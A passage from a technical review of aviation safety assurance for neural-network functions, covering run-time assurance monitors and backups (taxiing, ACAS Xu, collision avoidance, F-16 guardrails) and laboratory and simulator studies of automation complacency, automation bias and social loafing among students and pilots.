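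Most of the images were synthetic too. Dario and colleagues left out LARD's real footage because they had trained their network only on synthetic images. Valentin and colleagues (2025) call for further tests on real images.

None of the landing studies used data from a fleet in service. Evidence is also scarce in medicine, according to a review of AI monitoring in healthcare that Naveed and colleagues cite. Researchers could use fleet data to measure how often unfamiliar images occur, which largely determines how many alarms are false. They could also measure how many errors a monitor misses, but only if somebody labels images that the monitor has accepted.

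## Simulation and flight trials of backup control

In run-time assurance, a monitor switches control from a complex function, such as a neural network, to a simpler, verified backup when the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit. With this design, engineers have to prove that the monitor and the backup will keep the aircraft safe whatever the network does, which can be easier than proving that the network itself is safe.

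### How control changes hands

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the "simplex architecture", which control engineers proposed in 1998. The network normally steers, while a safety monitor tracks the aircraft's motion, the network's commands or both. If either exceeds a threshold, the monitor activates a switch that disconnects the network and connects the recovery function, which might be a conventional program that makes the aircraft brake or climb. Another component checks the sensor data before the monitor uses them, for example by rejecting a compass heading of 400 degrees.

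The threshold has to lie well inside the real safety limit, because the aircraft keeps moving while the monitor and the backup do their work. In this invented example, a network steers an aircraft along a runway, and the wheels leave the pavement if the aircraft strays more than 12 metres from the centreline. The backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared. Sensing, deciding and switching take one second in total, and the monitor's estimate of the aircraft's position may be wrong by 1.5 metres. In the worst case the designers consider, the aircraft moves one metre sideways for every five it travels, and keeps doing so until it stops. At a speed of v metres per second, the latest safe threshold, in metres from the centreline, is

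12 − 1.5 − (v + v²/4)/5

| Speed (metres per second) | Sideways movement during the delay | Sideways movement while braking | Latest safe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 m | 1.25 m | 8.25 m |
| 10 | 2 m | 5 m | 3.5 m |
| 15 | 3 m | 11.25 m | None |

At 15 metres per second, or about 29 knots, even a monitor that intervened at the centreline would be too late, so the designers would have to limit the speed.

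A larger error in the monitor's position estimate lowers the threshold at which it must stop the aircraft and raises the readings possible on a normal run. Suppose the network normally keeps the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. With a position error of up to 1.5 metres, the monitor may read up to 3 metres on a normal run, which is below the threshold of 3.5 metres for the middle speed. If the error grew to 2.5 metres, the threshold would have to fall to 2.5 metres, while readings on a normal run could reach 4 metres, so the monitor would stop aircraft that were in no danger.

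The designers also need a rule for switching back to the network. If the network regained control as soon as the aircraft was inside the threshold, a faulty network could steer it out again, and control would pass back and forth. The monitor might instead return control only after the aircraft had stayed within one metre of the centreline for five seconds and the network's position estimate agreed with the monitor's own. For some faults, the safest rule is to leave the network off until engineers have examined it.

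### The ASTM practice

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets requirements for this architecture. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote it mainly for uncrewed aircraft but says it may also suit crewed ones. Designers must quantify every delay from the sensor's measurement to the end of the recovery. They must also work out the system's coverage, meaning the conditions in which at least one monitor and one backup are both known to work, and use the system only in those conditions. If the monitor works in 90% of conditions and the backup in 95%, the coverage could be as low as 85%.

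Under the practice, the complex function does not need the usual development evidence, but the components around it do. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if the function needs assurance level A, the monitor, the switch and the backup need it too. The backup may perform less well than the network, but it must be safe wherever the network operates.

One stated aim is to let companies improve the complex function after approval with little new certification work. This could help with retraining, which makes earlier flight hours a poor guide to the new network. Those hours would still count as evidence for an unchanged backup and for a monitor that tracks only the aircraft's motion. A monitor that inspects the network's internal values would need new tests.

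The practice includes an FAA software specialist's example of an autopilot that continues to learn in flight. The monitor limits what the autopilot can do, and the pilot can disconnect it. Regulators do not yet accept learning in flight. EASA also refuses to lower the assurance level of a redundant machine-learning component, which may limit how far a European manufacturer could rely on the practice. ASTM warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed function.

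### A network that steers on the ground

Taxiing is a convenient first test of backup control because the backup can simply stop the aircraft. Boeing's TaxiNet, a neural network, uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance and angle from the centreline. A conventional controller converts these estimates into steering. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The researchers varied the time of day and starting position in simulation. An aircraft that started up to 8 metres off the line had to come within 1.5 metres of it in ten seconds and stay there.

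Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how engineers at Collins Aerospace added monitors to a taxiing network of this kind. Each of three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network:

- a satellite navigation monitor, which the system normally preferred;
- a conventional image-processing program that looked for the painted line, and could also correct the satellite estimate;
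- an inertial monitor, which calculated the position from measured accelerations if the other two were unavailable.

A fourth monitor assessed whether the camera images resembled the training data, and helped to decide when the aircraft could resume after an intervention.

The system could halt the aircraft, slow it or let the network continue. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave both the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft had to stop on the runway less often. In the invented example, halving the speed from 10 to 5 metres per second more than doubles the distance the aircraft can stray before the backup has to act.

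To test the system, the engineers deliberately trained networks on incomplete data. One network saw only morning images and then had to steer at four in the afternoon. Another saw only afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer does not report the number of runs, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can handle these defects but not how often it would fail. Collins Aerospace calls the defect "simulated", and the engineers chose it knowing that shadows change during the day.

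More recent work has focused on regulatory approval. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) combines statistical analysis with runtime monitoring to help meet EASA's objectives for a similar network. Boeing has also demonstrated automated taxiing and runway-safety systems on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, in a project with EASA. According to Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, the project's purpose is to establish what regulators should require.

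### What the proofs about ACAS Xu cover

Researchers can examine some networks more thoroughly before flight. The most studied are experimental versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft that advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn. Its designers calculated the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that neural networks could approximate the table using about 3 megabytes.

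The experimental version has 45 networks, and the system chooses among them based on its previous advice and the time left before the aircraft come too close. Each network has only 300 neurons and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. By comparison, the taxiing network in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) has about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters, and takes 360-by-200-pixel images as input.

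Formal verification can prove that a network's output has a certain property for every input in a given range, including inputs that were never tested. For example, one property of the ACAS Xu networks is that they never advise "no turn" when an aircraft within a certain range is directly ahead and approaching. Researchers specified ten such properties, which amount to 186 checks because some apply to all 45 networks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses these checks to compare verification programs, but allows only 116 seconds for each.

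Other researchers looked for places where a tiny change in the input would change the advice. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) reports proofs for 177 input regions. The advice could not change at all in 125 of them, while in the other 52 the proof ruled out only particular wrong answers. The search in *DeepSafe* (2017) found such changes in six groups of similar inputs, but ACAS Xu experts considered them unimportant borderline cases.

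All these proofs concern a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice, because each turn changes the input to the next network. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed such sequences and found encounters that ended in near-collisions. In one of them, an aircraft flying at about 650 knots approaches a slower one from behind, starting ten nautical miles away. The slower aircraft, flying at 68 knots, has already cleared the faster one's path. The networks then advise the slower aircraft to turn right, which eventually leads to a near-collision that would not have happened without the advice.

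These were early prototypes, as the title indicates, so the result does not mean that every collision-avoidance network is unsafe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved that simplified networks were safe over whole encounters, given a model of how the aircraft move. Such a proof covers only the movements in the model.

A recent alternative is to correct the network's errors in advance. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to imitate the tables of two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They then compared each network with every entry in its table. In the best configurations, the networks matched at least 97% of entries, and the researchers stored corrections for the rest in a small table. In flight,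 the system checks this small table first and uses the network only if it finds no correction. For the turning system, the network and corrections together took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table.

The developers have already listed all the errors, so this design does not need a monitor to recognise one in flight. But "correct" means only that the system agrees with the original table, so any bad advice in the table remains. The guarantee also applies only to the exact situations in the table, and real encounters usually fall between them. The system would have to round each encounter to a listed one or rely on answers that nobody has checked. Full collision-avoidance tables can be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones in the study.

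### A backup planner for collision avoidance

The trials with a safety monitor used a different network. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes a Boeing system that learned by trial and reward to steer around another aircraft and return to its route. It succeeded in 98% of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. In most of the failures, the other aircraft started so close that a conflict was probably unavoidable. The simulations made the task easier because the other aircraft flew a fixed course and the system had perfect data on that aircraft's position and speed. The researchers concluded that the system needed a safety monitor. They demonstrated it on a full-size aircraft in Washington State in 2021 but left the flight data for another paper.

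The network produces a route of 20 points, 20 seconds apart, rather than moving the controls directly, so a monitor can check the route before the aircraft follows it. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, shows such a monitor, developed by Collins Aerospace. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path, compares it with two routes, one from the network and one from a conventional backup planner, and selects which to fly. The demonstrations included various encounters, a moving storm and an intentionally defective network. As with the taxiing trials, Cofer does not report the number of runs or how many succeeded.

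Formal verification of the same network showed that it always turned away when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, but not always when the other aircraft was approaching at the minimum distance. A test with random encounters could easily miss such a case. The backup planner could still be useful there if the monitor predicted the conflict early enough.

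Conventional collision-avoidance logic is closer to entering service. *Reliable Robotics completes FAA contract for detect-and-avoid data collection flights* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports flight tests of the FAA's ACAS X algorithm with remote pilots and simulated traffic near airports. The article does not mention a neural network. The FAA will use the data as it completes certification standards.

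### When automation backs up the pilot

The same architecture can protect an aircraft from its pilot's mistakes. ASTM gives the example of automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force has installed on F-16 fighters. In this case, the pilot is the complex function. ASTM notes that a pilot's licence is some evidence of competence, but a licensed pilot can still become disoriented or lose consciousness, particularly in a fighter's tight turns. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up, and returns control once the aircraft is heading clear of the ground.

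Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so the system has to wait as long as it safely can. Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second, losing 100 metres of height each second. If it takes one second to roll level and then pulls up at five times the force of gravity, it loses about 240 metres before it stops descending. The system has to act above that height, with a margin for errors in the terrain map and the aircraft's position. The aircraft would lose another 100 metres for each extra second of delay.

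Newer designs take control gradually. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested one on a modified F-16. Its computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup manoeuvre started immediately. The remaining safety margin is

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ(T, x)), min h(φ(s, x)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ T }

Here x is the aircraft's current state and φ(s, x) is its state after s seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The function h measures how far the aircraft is from its limits, and h_b measures how securely it ends the T-second manoeuvre in a condition that the backup can maintain. As long as h_I is not negative, the backup can save the aircraft. When this margin is large, the pilot has full control. As it shrinks, the system mixes in more of the backup's commands, and at the limit the backup takes over completely.

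In five flights, pilots flew 14 scenarios with limits on altitude, acceleration and the area in which the aircraft could fly. The system enforced every limit, even when the pilots tried to break them. If the scenarios count as independent trials, 14 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 19% per scenario, at 95% confidence. The researchers designed the system to supervise AI as well, but these flights tested it only with a human pilot. In NASA flight tests on uncrewed aircraft, a safety system ran separately from an unassured autopilot, and either the system or a pilot could start the emergency response (Ancel, 2024).

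Garmin's emergency autoland takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can also start by itself if the pilot stops responding. Press reports described its first use in a real emergency in December 2025. If they are right, that single success, taken alone, rules out only success rates below 5% at 95% confidence.

The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system and Garmin's autoland are conventional software. They show that automation can be a practical backup for a pilot, but not that a monitor can detect a neural network's mistakes.

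### Shared sensors and missing substitutes

A monitor may fail at the same time as the network if both rely on the same sensor. In the taxiing system, glare could affect both the network and the program that looked for the painted line. If interference also blocked satellite navigation, only the inertial monitor would remain. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in its measured acceleration would put the calculated position off by about 2 metres after 20 seconds, which is too much for the invented example. But the aircraft in that example needs only six seconds to stop from 10 metres per second, and the error by then would be less than 20 centimetres. A monitor too inaccurate for normal taxiing may therefore be accurate enough to use while the aircraft stops.

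The Collins inertial monitor takes its starting position from one of the other monitors, so if that position is wrong, it carries the error forward. Using different sensors therefore reduces the risk of a common-cause failure but does not eliminate it.

Cofer (2020) raises a more basic objection, asking whether designers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For collision avoidance they probably can, because conventional methods already exist. In his 2023 slides, Cofer notes that such functions don't need networks, which mainly save memory or computing time. Machine learning is most useful for vision, which is also the hardest function to verify, so the best backups tend to exist for the functions that need neural networks least.

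Supporters of run-time assurance can reply that the backup only has to reach a safe state, not do the network's job, and that what counts as safe can vary. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone whose safety system ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over a populated one. That outcome is unacceptable for a crewed aircraft, but if its landing network fails, a conventional autopilot can go around without seeing the runway. The autopilot needs the aircraft's attitude and airspeed and the position of nearby obstacles, all of which it can get without a camera.

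A go-around only postpones the landing. If the camera fails again on the next approach, the aircraft needs another way to land, such as satellite guidance or a pilot. The reply is even weaker for a network that detects other aircraft. If it misses a glider without a transponder, the monitor receives no sign of the error and the backup has no information about what to avoid. A radar might detect the glider, but designers would be adding a second detection system with its own errors instead of a simple check.

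In many designs, a person fills this gap. The learning autopilot in the ASTM practice has the pilot as its second backup, and Nagarajan and colleagues say that test programmes for autonomous vehicles commonly rely on a safety pilot to deal with anything unexpected. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* that aviation's current safety methods depend on a human taking over when an automatic function fails. They argue that with fewer pilots on board, automation would have to deal with more of those failures itself.

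## Laboratory experiments on people supervising automation

If no automatic monitor recognises a network's error, the crew has to notice it, in some cases at least 99% of the time. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured people's detection rate, which is the share of automation failures they notice in time. They usually give volunteers several computer tasks, automate one and make the automation fail without warning.

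### Constant and changing reliability

Much of this research follows a design that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty participants spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a program monitored the gauges for faults.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe the procedure in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report on 24 participants. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, one of four gauges drifted out of range. The program usually lit a red warning and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. In one group, the program caught 87.5% of the faults in every block for half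 the participants and 56.25% for the other half, leaving them two and seven faults per block, respectively, to find. In the other group, its reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes.

The group with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the program missed, while the group with constant reliability caught far fewer. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey gives the averages for the 1993 experiment as 82% and 33%, respectively. Both groups in the 1992 report had done well when they watched the gauges without the program, so the constant-reliability group knew how to do the task. The researchers called the effect complacency and suggested that people who work with an unchanging system form an early opinion of it and stop questioning that opinion.

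In the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the program off. The constant-reliability group then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than the other group.

When participants had only the gauges to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the program's reliability changed. The poor results therefore depended on participants having other tasks to do at the same time. A pilot who is also talking to a controller and configuring the aircraft is in a similar position to the participants who had to steer and manage fuel.

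Later studies agree on the main effect but not on all the details. The 1992 report found no significant difference between the two levels of constant reliability. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people without pilot training on a similar simulation and found more complacency when reliability was constant and high. The 1992 comparison may have been too small to show this, with only about six people at each level.

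In both studies the automation failed often. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) staged just one failure in a session, which is closer to what a pilot might experience, and found that people were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

### Missed events and bad advice

An automated aid can mislead people by staying silent or by giving wrong advice. Skitka measured both effects with 80 students in *Automation*, a report to NASA. The students tracked a target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. There were 100 events over about 67 minutes. The aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

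| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid helped the students overall because it was usually right. But they missed about 14 times as many of the unannounced events as students who had no aid. Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although a glance at the gauges or map would have exposed each one. Even the students without an aid caught only 97% of the six unannounced events, less than the 99% a manufacturer might need.

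Too much trust in the aid doesn't fully explain these errors, because the students underestimated its reliability. They estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still didn't check it enough. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Other experiments suggest how people come to follow wrong advice. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews two studies in which people supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could open the raw data to check its diagnosis. When the diagnosis was wrong, 21% of participants accepted it in one study and 75% in the other. Most of those who accepted it had not opened all the data they needed to check it.

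Manzey and colleagues also found that some people in their own experiments saw the contradictory data but discounted it, while others looked at it without taking it in. A record of what a person looked at can therefore overstate how much they checked. This would also apply to a cockpit study that relied on eye tracking.

### How much the automation does

Designers can limit an automated aid to gathering information, or let it also diagnose, recommend and act. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on the effects of this choice. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but leaves people less aware of the situation and worse at recovering from failures. Onnasch and colleagues found that the harm was most likely when automation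 moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly the step from Level 1A (information) to Level 1B (suggestions) in EASA's scheme.

Individual experiments are less consistent. Manzey and colleagues gave 56 engineering students either no aid or one of three aids. The first diagnosed faults, the second also recommended actions, and the third carried out the actions once the student agreed. All three aids improved performance on the main task. Students who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they returned to manual control, but complacency and bias didn't depend on which aid they had. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people coped better with a total failure after using the most automated aid. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses, possibly because the design gave them a fixed period in which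 to veto its actions.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use such results to predict performance in a complex workplace at all. They consider simple and complex systems fundamentally different, so a rule derived from experiments with a few gauges and a joystick may not hold in a control room. This objection seems fair for the size of the effects, and probably for the exact point at which more automation becomes harmful. The basic trade-off is easier to accept, because someone who no longer has to produce an answer has less reason to look at the evidence for it.

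### Two people watching the same system

The usual proposal for catching what one person misses is to add a second person. Skitka tested this with 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

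Across individuals and pairs, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%, and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person did not significantly change either figure. If each partner had missed 31% independently, pairs would have missed only about 10%. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, a benefit that large would have been hard to miss, but a smaller one could have gone undetected. In the published version, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick conclude that pairs and individuals were equally likely to make each kind of error.

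The experiment couldn't show why adding a second person didn't help. Perhaps both partners missed the same events, or each paid less attention because the other was there. Psychologists call the second effect social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group than alone.

Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013) measured this effect by recording what each person checked. In both experiments, people who believed a second person was watching the same automated process checked it less and missed more failures than people who believed they were alone. But people working alone checked so thoroughly that a pair could have done little better.

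In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey made the task harder. Thirty-six people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. They did mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant and supervised a program that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, they had to start within five seconds and open two sets of raw data. All 144 of the program's diagnoses were correct. Some participants worked alone. The others each had a partner who supervised the same program at the next workstation, but a partition separated the two and they couldn't talk to each other.

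| | Share of diagnoses fully checked |
|---|---|
| One person working alone | 78% |
| Each partner in a pair | 59% |
| At least one partner in a pair | 87% |
| Pair, if each partner checked 59% independently (calculated) | 83% |
| Pair, if each partner checked 78% independently (calculated) | 95% |

Pairs checked slightly more diagnoses than two people would if each independently checked 59%, so the partners weren't skipping the same ones. They lost most of the benefit of a second checker because each partner checked less. In the two-checker formula, having a partner raised p, while r stayed close to zero.

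Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the benefit of a second person, because pairs checked 87% of diagnoses, which wasn't significantly more than the 78% checked by individuals. That is a strong conclusion to draw from 36 people, and the second person may have reduced the share of unchecked diagnoses by about 40%, from 22% to 13%. The trend over time supports their view better. Pairs checked clearly more for the first eight minutes, but then people working alone began checking more while each partner in a pair checked slightly less, and most of the difference disappeared.

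Because the program never failed, this experiment measured how much people checked the program but not how well they detected failures. Cymek included failures in two further experiments, reported in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018). People with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs as a whole did no better than individuals.

A loss of this size does the most harm when individuals are good at the task. If a person alone catches 60% of failures, a 25% loss leaves each partner catching 45%, and two independent partners still catch 70% between them. If a person alone catches 95%, each partner catches 71% and the pair catches 92%, which is worse than one person alone. Under these assumptions, a second person stops helping once one person alone catches about 89%. Nobody has shown that the loss stays at 25% for very good checkers, but the calculation is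 a reason not to assume that adding people helps. Cymek and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Sagan (2004), who assumed that individual reliability falls by about 15% as people are added. Under that assumption, teams of two or three do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

People can also become less careful when their partner is a robot. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), people inspected circuit boards either alone or after a robot had inspected them. According to Talking Logistics' *"Social Loafing" in Human-Robot Teams* (2023), on five critical occasions people who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects, while people who worked alone found 4.2. This drop of about a fifth is close to what Cymek measured with human partners. According to Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks*, the participants saw the robot's work but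 did not work with it directly. If the effect also occurs in cockpits, a runtime monitor could make pilots less careful about the errors it doesn't flag.

### What reduces the errors

Telling people to check is not very effective. In Skitka's experiment with pairs, participants who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong ones. Those told they must verify them followed 3.31, and those also taught about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only the last group did significantly better. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction made no significant difference.

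None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed, possibly because silence doesn't prompt people to check anything, as a wrong instruction can. This is discouraging for the use of networks to detect other aircraft or obstacles, because the networks' most dangerous errors are likely to be silent.

Experiencing failures affects people's behaviour more than being warned about them. In the life-support studies, people were more likely to accept diagnoses without verifying them if the aid had never failed during their training. Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed behaviour more than a period of good performance by the aid did. An airline could therefore make an AI system fail during simulator training. But the experiments followed people for hours at most, so they don't show how long the effect would last if the system then worked perfectly for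 years.

Varying the system's reliability, as in the 1993 experiment, also helped people stay alert. But the system missed almost half of the faults at its low-reliability setting, and no airline would deliberately make a landing system less reliable in service. Simulator instructors could vary how often the system fails from one session to the next, but the experiment didn't test whether alertness gained in a simulator carries over to a system with constant reliability.

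Holding each person accountable produced the clearest benefit for pairs. In Cymek's 2018 study, some partners expected the researchers to evaluate only the team, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much and found about as many failures as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than individuals. In the 2013 study, people who expected individual feedback also loafed less. Holding pilots individually accountable would require a record of who checked what, and their unions want any such data protected from punitive use. Feedback intended for training might meet that condition, but the experiments tested only harmless feedback to volunteers.

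Designers could also make each of two people solely responsible for half of the diagnoses. Neither could then rely on the other, but nobody would catch what either one missed. A better arrangement might make both people responsible for the same result but give them different evidence, such as instruments for one and the view outside for the other. This could reduce both loafing and shared errors. The pair experiments above don't show whether it would work, because in all of them both partners watched the same process with the same information.

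### How much checking is enough

In these experiments, every missed failure counts as a sign that the person should have checked more. Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that a person with several tasks can't watch everything all the time, and will sometimes miss a failure even when dividing their attention as well as possible. In their view, a person is complacent only if they check less often than an ideal supervisor would.

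The 1992 procedure illustrates the point. A fault stayed visible for ten seconds. Someone who looked at the gauges every T seconds, and noticed any fault that was visible at that moment, would catch a share of

10/T, for T of at least 10 seconds

A detection rate of 33% therefore corresponds to looking at the gauges every 30 seconds, and a rate of 82% to looking about every 12 seconds. The detection rate alone does not show that 30 seconds is too long. The researchers had also told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the gauges were automated, while still asking them to catch whatever the automation missed.

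For a simple case, the ideal interval can be calculated. Suppose each look costs c in lost attention, failures occur at a rate of λ per second, and each second that a failure goes unnoticed costs k. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average, so the total cost per second is c/T + λkT/2. This is lowest when

T = √(2c/(λk))

If failures become 100 times rarer and nothing else changes, the ideal interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Someone who rightly checked an unreliable system every 30 seconds should then check only every five minutes.

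Social loafing can be sensible for the same reason. If a partner already checks 78% of the diagnoses and both people choose independently, a second person's check matters only for the other 22%, so it is worth less than a quarter of what it would be if that person worked alone. Individual feedback gives each person a separate reason to check, which may be why it worked.

But several results are hard to explain as ideal behaviour. The constant-reliability groups in 1992 didn't differ significantly in detection, although one had to catch seven faults per block and the other only two. An ideal supervisor would have looked more often when there were seven. The group with alternating reliability caught far more faults without doing significantly worse at tracking, so the others could apparently have checked more without tracking much worse. In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid didn't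 track any better or find the work any easier than students without it, so any attention they saved by not checking had no measurable benefit.

The objection is right about how to define complacency, but it probably doesn't explain the whole effect. If a fault has to be corrected within 20 seconds, a pilot who looks every five minutes will catch it in time in only about 7% of cases, even if that interval is ideal for the pilot's workload. The manufacturer would still need an alert, an automatic backup or a pilot with fewer other tasks.

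### From the laboratory to the cockpit

The participants in these experiments were mostly students with very little practice. Skitka's participants had two five-minute practice trials, whereas airline pilots train for years to scan their instruments and can die if they miss something important. Both differences suggest pilots would do better. On the other hand, most sessions were much shorter than a working shift, and the participants knew researchers were watching. Robohub quotes a researcher from the robot study as saying that motivation tends to fall much further in longer, routine shifts with little feedback.

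Failures were also far more common than they would be in service. Even the more reliable program in the 1992 experiment missed 12 faults an hour, about 1.2 million times the failure rate of a system that just meets the limit for major failures, which is one every 100,000 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would meet such a failure once in 125 years on average. The studies of training suggest that people with so little experience of the system being wrong would check it less.

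An experiment can reproduce this rarity only by giving each participant a single, unexpected failure, so each participant provides only one observation. By the rule of three, researchers who wanted to show that people catch at least 99% of such failures would need about 300 participants, all of whom caught the failure. The experiments described here were all smaller, and they included many misses. They can show that one arrangement works better than another, but not that any arrangement comes close to 99%.

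Most of the aids were simple programs that the researchers made fail at chosen moments, so the results are weak evidence of how people respond to a neural network's particular mistakes. In medicine, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions presented as an AI system's output. Wrong suggestions made radiologists significantly less accurate at every level of experience. This shows that professionals can follow bad advice in their own field when they believe it comes from AI, but a radiologist studying a still image has more time than a pilot on approach.

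A network's errors may also be harder to check than those in the laboratory. The students in Skitka's experiment could spot a wrong instruction by glancing at gauges that were always right. A pilot supervising a network that detects other aircraft has to look for them through the same haze that caused the network's error, without knowing whether any are there.

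## Simulator studies with licensed pilots and controllers

Since the 1990s, researchers have used simulators to test whether licensed pilots and controllers supervise automation better than students do, by making familiar equipment fail without warning. The professionals also missed many of the failures, despite having years of practice and knowing how serious a mistake could be.

### Airline pilots and a false fire warning

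*Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported an experiment with 25 airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft. During simulated flights, the automation made errors that it did not announce, such as failing to load a new altitude or setting the wrong radio frequency. The pilots missed about 55% of these errors, even though other displays showed the correct information. The students in Skitka's experiment missed 41% of the events their aid failed to announce. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the pilots' task was more realistic and more demanding, but they provide no evidence that experience solves the problem.

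The pilots also received a false message that an engine was on fire. Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. None of these supported the message, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they were likely to "remember" other signs of fire that had never appeared. This makes it more likely that they had acted on the message without checking it than that they had shut down a healthy engine as a precaution. The precaution might have been reasonable, because an airliner can fly safely with one engine shut down, while a real fire could destroy the aircraft. But pilots who had weighed those risks should have remembered that the message was the only sign of fire. The false memories also mean that investigators can't rely on a pilot's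 memory to establish what the pilot checked.

Mosier and colleagues made some of the pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only in a later analysis, which doesn't establish whether feeling accountable made pilots careful or careful pilots were more likely to say they felt accountable. An airline that only told its pilots they were responsible for the automation's errors might therefore gain very little.

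### Crews and lone pilots

Airliners have two pilots, so an experiment on pilots flying alone could exaggerate automation bias. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, 2001) compared professional crews with pilots flying alone and found that the crews were still prone to it. Some crews also remembered signs of a fire that had not been there, so the second pilot did not always correct the first one's memory.

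The researchers also trained pilots about automation bias and changed the displays. Neither had a measurable effect, although similar training had reduced the number of wrong instructions that the students in Skitka's study followed. The best predictors of a pilot's performance were how well the pilot had done on an earlier flight without these interventions and how important the event was. Pilots caught more of the most important errors, which is reassuring, but they can prioritise an error only if they recognise that it matters.

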